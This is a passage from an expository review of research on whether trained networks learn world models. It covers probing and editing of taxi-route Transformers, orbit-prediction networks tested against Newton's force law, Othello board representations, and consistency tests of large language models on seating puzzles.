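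That comparison rules out only one kind of error. Changing one direction in a correct route leaves the rest of the route making sense, so the algorithm only has to add a false street to the correct next intersection. A network that tracks its position incorrectly could continue with turns that make sense only from another intersection, and the algorithm would have to add a street to that intersection.

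The network that did best on the state tests also handled detours best, but the training data could explain both results, so the table does not establish that robust generalisation requires the true model. Random walks already wander, so a trip with detours resembles them. If the training set contains only shortest routes, a trip with detours is outside its support.

### A good map behind the errors

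In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) found a much better map inside the random-walk network than its routes had suggested. For 99.6 per cent of intersections, they could read the taxi's position from the activations with at least 90 per cent accuracy. They also edited the encoded position to place the taxi at a different intersection, one move from its destination. For 94 per cent of the intersections they could test, the network then usually chose the correct move from the new position. Another probe correctly predicted where 89 per cent of legal turns would lead at intersections it had not trained on.

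The errors arose mainly because the network sometimes failed to track the taxi's position. It represents 4,516 intersections in a small part of its activation space, so their representations overlap. When the signal for the true position is weak, the signal for another intersection can be stronger, and the network may output a turn that is legal only at that other intersection.

The signal became especially weak when a trip had lasted at least 60 moves and the destination was still at least 20 moves away. Such situations made up 0.1 per cent of the training distribution but 5.4 per cent of the trips used to draw the map, a 54-fold increase in frequency that can make a rare error common.

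Beckmann and colleagues then strengthened the signal for the correct position after every move. The share of trips without an illegal turn rose from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent. With frequent adversarial detours, success rose from 63.1 to 71.9 per cent. Position errors therefore caused some of the failures, but over a quarter of the trips with detours still failed.

They also questioned the test that compares two routes to the same place. In all 146 pairs they inspected, the activations encoded the correct shared intersection after both routes, yet 94 pairs failed. The network's errors came later, during long and unusual continuations. A low score therefore doesn't prove that a network represents one place as two.

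The random-walk network has much of the true model's structure, but it doesn't reliably compute the same function. This is evidence against the sufficiency claim, unless "recovering the true model" also means using it reliably.

The networks trained on shortest routes, by contrast, do seem to lack a good map. By the same measure of at least 90 per cent accuracy, Beckmann and colleagues could read only 12.7 per cent of intersections from the network trained on plain shortest routes, and 17.1 per cent from the one trained with traffic. These networks almost never completed a trip with frequent adversarial detours.

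### Predicting orbits without the force law

Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses, and Isaac Newton later explained them by a force. The gravitational force between a planet and its sun is

F = G · m₁ · m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network trained to predict orbits would learn this law.

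A Transformer with 109 million weights was trained on orbits from ten million simulated solar systems. It predicted orbits in new systems extremely accurately, with an R² above 0.9999. It was then fine-tuned to predict the force on each planet of our own solar system, using the true force at 1 per cent of the points as training data. It predicted the force at the other points poorly.

In a larger version, they fine-tuned the network on forces from about 9,000 systems and used symbolic regression to find a formula for its predictions. They did this for five samples of systems and got five different formulas, none of them close to Newton's. One was

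F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 · m₁)),

which doesn't depend on distance at all. As a control, they predicted forces from the nearest examples in terms of the true masses, positions and velocities. Symbolic regression on those predictions recovered Newton's law in all five samples.

The five formulas show that the network's predictions didn't follow Newton's law. They don't show that the network contains five laws of gravity, because symbolic regression returns some formula even for predictions that follow no simple rule, and it can easily return a different one for each sample.

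The control also had the advantage of receiving the masses directly. A planet's own mass barely affects its orbit around a much heavier sun, so the network could hardly have inferred it from positions. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by including two force values from each test orbit in the fine-tuning data. In the test on our own solar system, they also scaled the forces on each planet so that mass didn't matter. The network still did badly, so missing information about mass can't be the whole explanation.

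A small test also covered three large language models: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received a planet's positions at 450 times and the force at ten of those times, and had to predict the remaining forces. The models were not told that these numbers were forces. Most of their predictions were poor. The test used only five solar systems, and all three models date from 2025.

### Training choices that lead to the force law

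Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to the format of the data. The original network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols and had to learn during training that, for example, symbol 3,000 was next to symbol 3,001. They found that the network's representations of these symbols formed only a rough map of space, with an R² of about 0.86, from which a network can't calculate r accurately.

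They therefore trained new Transformers that received the coordinates as ordinary numbers. A small error in one predicted position would affect the next prediction, and the predicted path of a planet could quickly end in the sun. Adding noise to the earlier positions during training made the networks much more resistant to these errors.

These changes still did not produce a precise representation of the force when the network could see the last 100 positions. A linear probe recovered the size and shape of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998), but the force less well (about 0.9). When the network could see only the last two positions, the probe recovered the force almost perfectly (about 0.999), but the ellipse less well (about 0.9).

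A short calculation explains why two positions lead to the force. Over a small time step Δt, Newton's laws give

next position ≈ 2 · (current position) − (previous position) + Δt² · (acceleration).

Suppose a planet follows a circle of radius 1, in units where its acceleration towards the sun is also 1, and the time step Δt is 0.2. If the planet was at (0.980, −0.199) one step ago and is now at (1, 0), doubling the current position and subtracting the previous one gives (1.020, 0.199). Adding the acceleration times Δt² reduces the first coordinate by 0.04, and the result, (0.980, 0.199), is the planet's next position, correct to three decimal places. A network given only two positions has to calculate something equivalent to the acceleration, while one given a hundred can fit an ellipse and continue it.

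Restricting the network to two positions therefore supplies part of the answer. The experiment also used one sun of constant mass, so it doesn't show that the network learned how force depends on mass.

For an undisturbed orbit, continuing the ellipse at the right speed and applying Newton's law give the same positions, so the two methods compute the same function with different structures. Liu and colleagues speculate that only a Newtonian model can generalise far outside the training data, but they did not test this. One possible test is to give the planet a sudden push. A network using two positions could predict the new orbit as soon as it had seen two positions after the push, while one that fits an ellipse to 100 positions might mix the old orbit with the new one. On undisturbed orbits, the networks given longer histories predicted more accurately because they were less sensitive to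 noise.

### Othello networks that represent the board

The strongest early evidence that networks recover an underlying model came from Othello, in which players place discs on an 8×8 board and flip any opposing discs they trap between their own. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a Transformer on 20 million random legal games, giving it only the squares where players moved. Its preferred next move was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time. When they removed from the training data every game that began with a particular one of the four opening moves, the error rate was still only 0.02 per cent, so the network can't simply have memorised games.

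Their two-layer probes read each square of the board with an error rate as low as 1.7 per cent, compared with about 26 per cent for an untrained network. Linear probes, which can only take weighted sums, were wrong more than 20 per cent of the time. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that this was because the probes were trained to distinguish black discs from white ones, whereas the network represents whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. Linear probes for that distinction were up to 99.6 per cent accurate.

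Li and colleagues also edited the network's representation of single squares. After the edits, its predicted set of legal moves contained 0.12 errors on average, counting both missing and illegal moves, compared with 2.68 if it had ignored the edits. For boards that no legal game can reach, the average was 0.06, compared with 2.59. So the network could apply the rules to boards far outside its training data, at least when the researchers put those boards directly into its activations.

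The board representation doesn't account for all of the network's behaviour. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, the network often identified the legal moves before the layer where a probe could first read the whole board. Late in a game, an empty square is more likely to be a legal move, so the network may use a simpler rule based on the square and its neighbours. Editing the board representation still changed the network's predictions at that stage, which suggests that both mechanisms operate together. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) describes this as a world model that only partially explains the network's behaviour.

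*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu, 2023) found that a linear probe could recover the state of an Othello board even from a single-layer network. High probe accuracy is therefore weaker evidence of a complete model of the game than it might seem.

The training games mattered too. Li and colleagues trained a second network on about 112,000 games from human championships, and 5.17 per cent of its preferred moves were illegal. When Vafa and colleagues applied their tests from the taxi study to both networks, the one trained on random games scored 0.98 for treating equivalent histories alike and the championship network scored 0.00. When random legal moves replaced 10 per cent of the networks' choices, the random-game network still produced a legal game 97 per cent of the time and the championship network only 5 per cent. The random games were both more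 varied and almost 180 times as numerous, so this comparison can't show which difference was responsible.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues gave each board an arbitrary yes-or-no label and fine-tuned networks on 100 examples to predict it. Even networks trained on random games did badly. The networks often gave different answers for the same board reached by different moves. They were also more likely to give the same answer for two different boards if those boards had the same legal moves. Vafa and colleagues take this as a sign that the networks recover only enough of the board to predict the next move.

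Beckmann and colleagues found similar grouping in the taxi network, where intersections with the same legal turns have similar representations. But the network also distinguished nearly all intersections. They argue that the grouping is useful because confusing two intersections with the same legal turns doesn't lead to an illegal move. So grouping by legal moves doesn't by itself show that a network fails to represent the underlying state.

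The Othello networks still learned useful new tasks despite their weak results on arbitrary labels. After training on random games, a Transformer learned to identify which player had more discs with 95.6 per cent accuracy, compared with 75.4 per cent for one that started from random weights.

### Larger models and broader data

The failures could support the claim about true models, because the networks learned shortcuts and broke down when conditions changed. If networks generally tend to learn shortcuts, larger ones should continue to fail, even with broader data. Alternatively, the training data and objective may not have identified the true model, which is the problem of underspecification again. In that case, size alone should help little, but the same kind of network should succeed once its data or training objective rules out the other models.

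The taxi experiments mostly support the explanation based on training data. The network trained on routes with traffic had about 17 times as many weights and 11 times as many examples as the one trained on plain shortest routes, but it handled detours no better. A network of the same size trained on random walks did far better, although it also had three times as many examples. Beckmann and colleagues found that a narrower random-walk network, with 384 dimensions instead of 1,600, completed 77.5 per cent of trips with frequent adversarial detours, compared with 63.1 per cent for the larger one. The two encoded intersections about equally well, but the smaller one lost track of its position less often.

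Beckmann and colleagues also improved the map by training another narrow network to predict its own next internal state as well as the next turn. A probe could then identify where the street led for 94.8 per cent of turns, up from 81.9 per cent. But the network was barely more robust to detours, with its success rate rising only from 77.5 to 78.5 per cent.

Evidence from large language models is less clear. Vafa, Chen and colleagues gave several of them puzzles about seating three people. GPT-4 solved every puzzle when the clues fixed the whole arrangement. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it often accepted a further clue after one set but rejected it after the other, scoring only 0.21 for consistency. Consistency rose from 0.18 to 0.25 between the 8-billion-weight and 70-billion-weight versions of Llama 3, and from 0.21 to 0.53 between the 72-billion-weight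 and 110-billion-weight versions of Qwen 1.5. All these models are now old, but GPT-4's results show that accuracy on the puzzles did not guarantee consistency.

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello, including Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. The models learned similar features of the board, and a method that matched these features to the board without labelled examples was up to 99 per cent accurate. This suggests that the board representation isn't peculiar to one small network. It doesn't show whether the larger models would handle unusual games better, because a model's board can be readable even when its play is unreliable, just as the taxi network's map and routes differed in quality.
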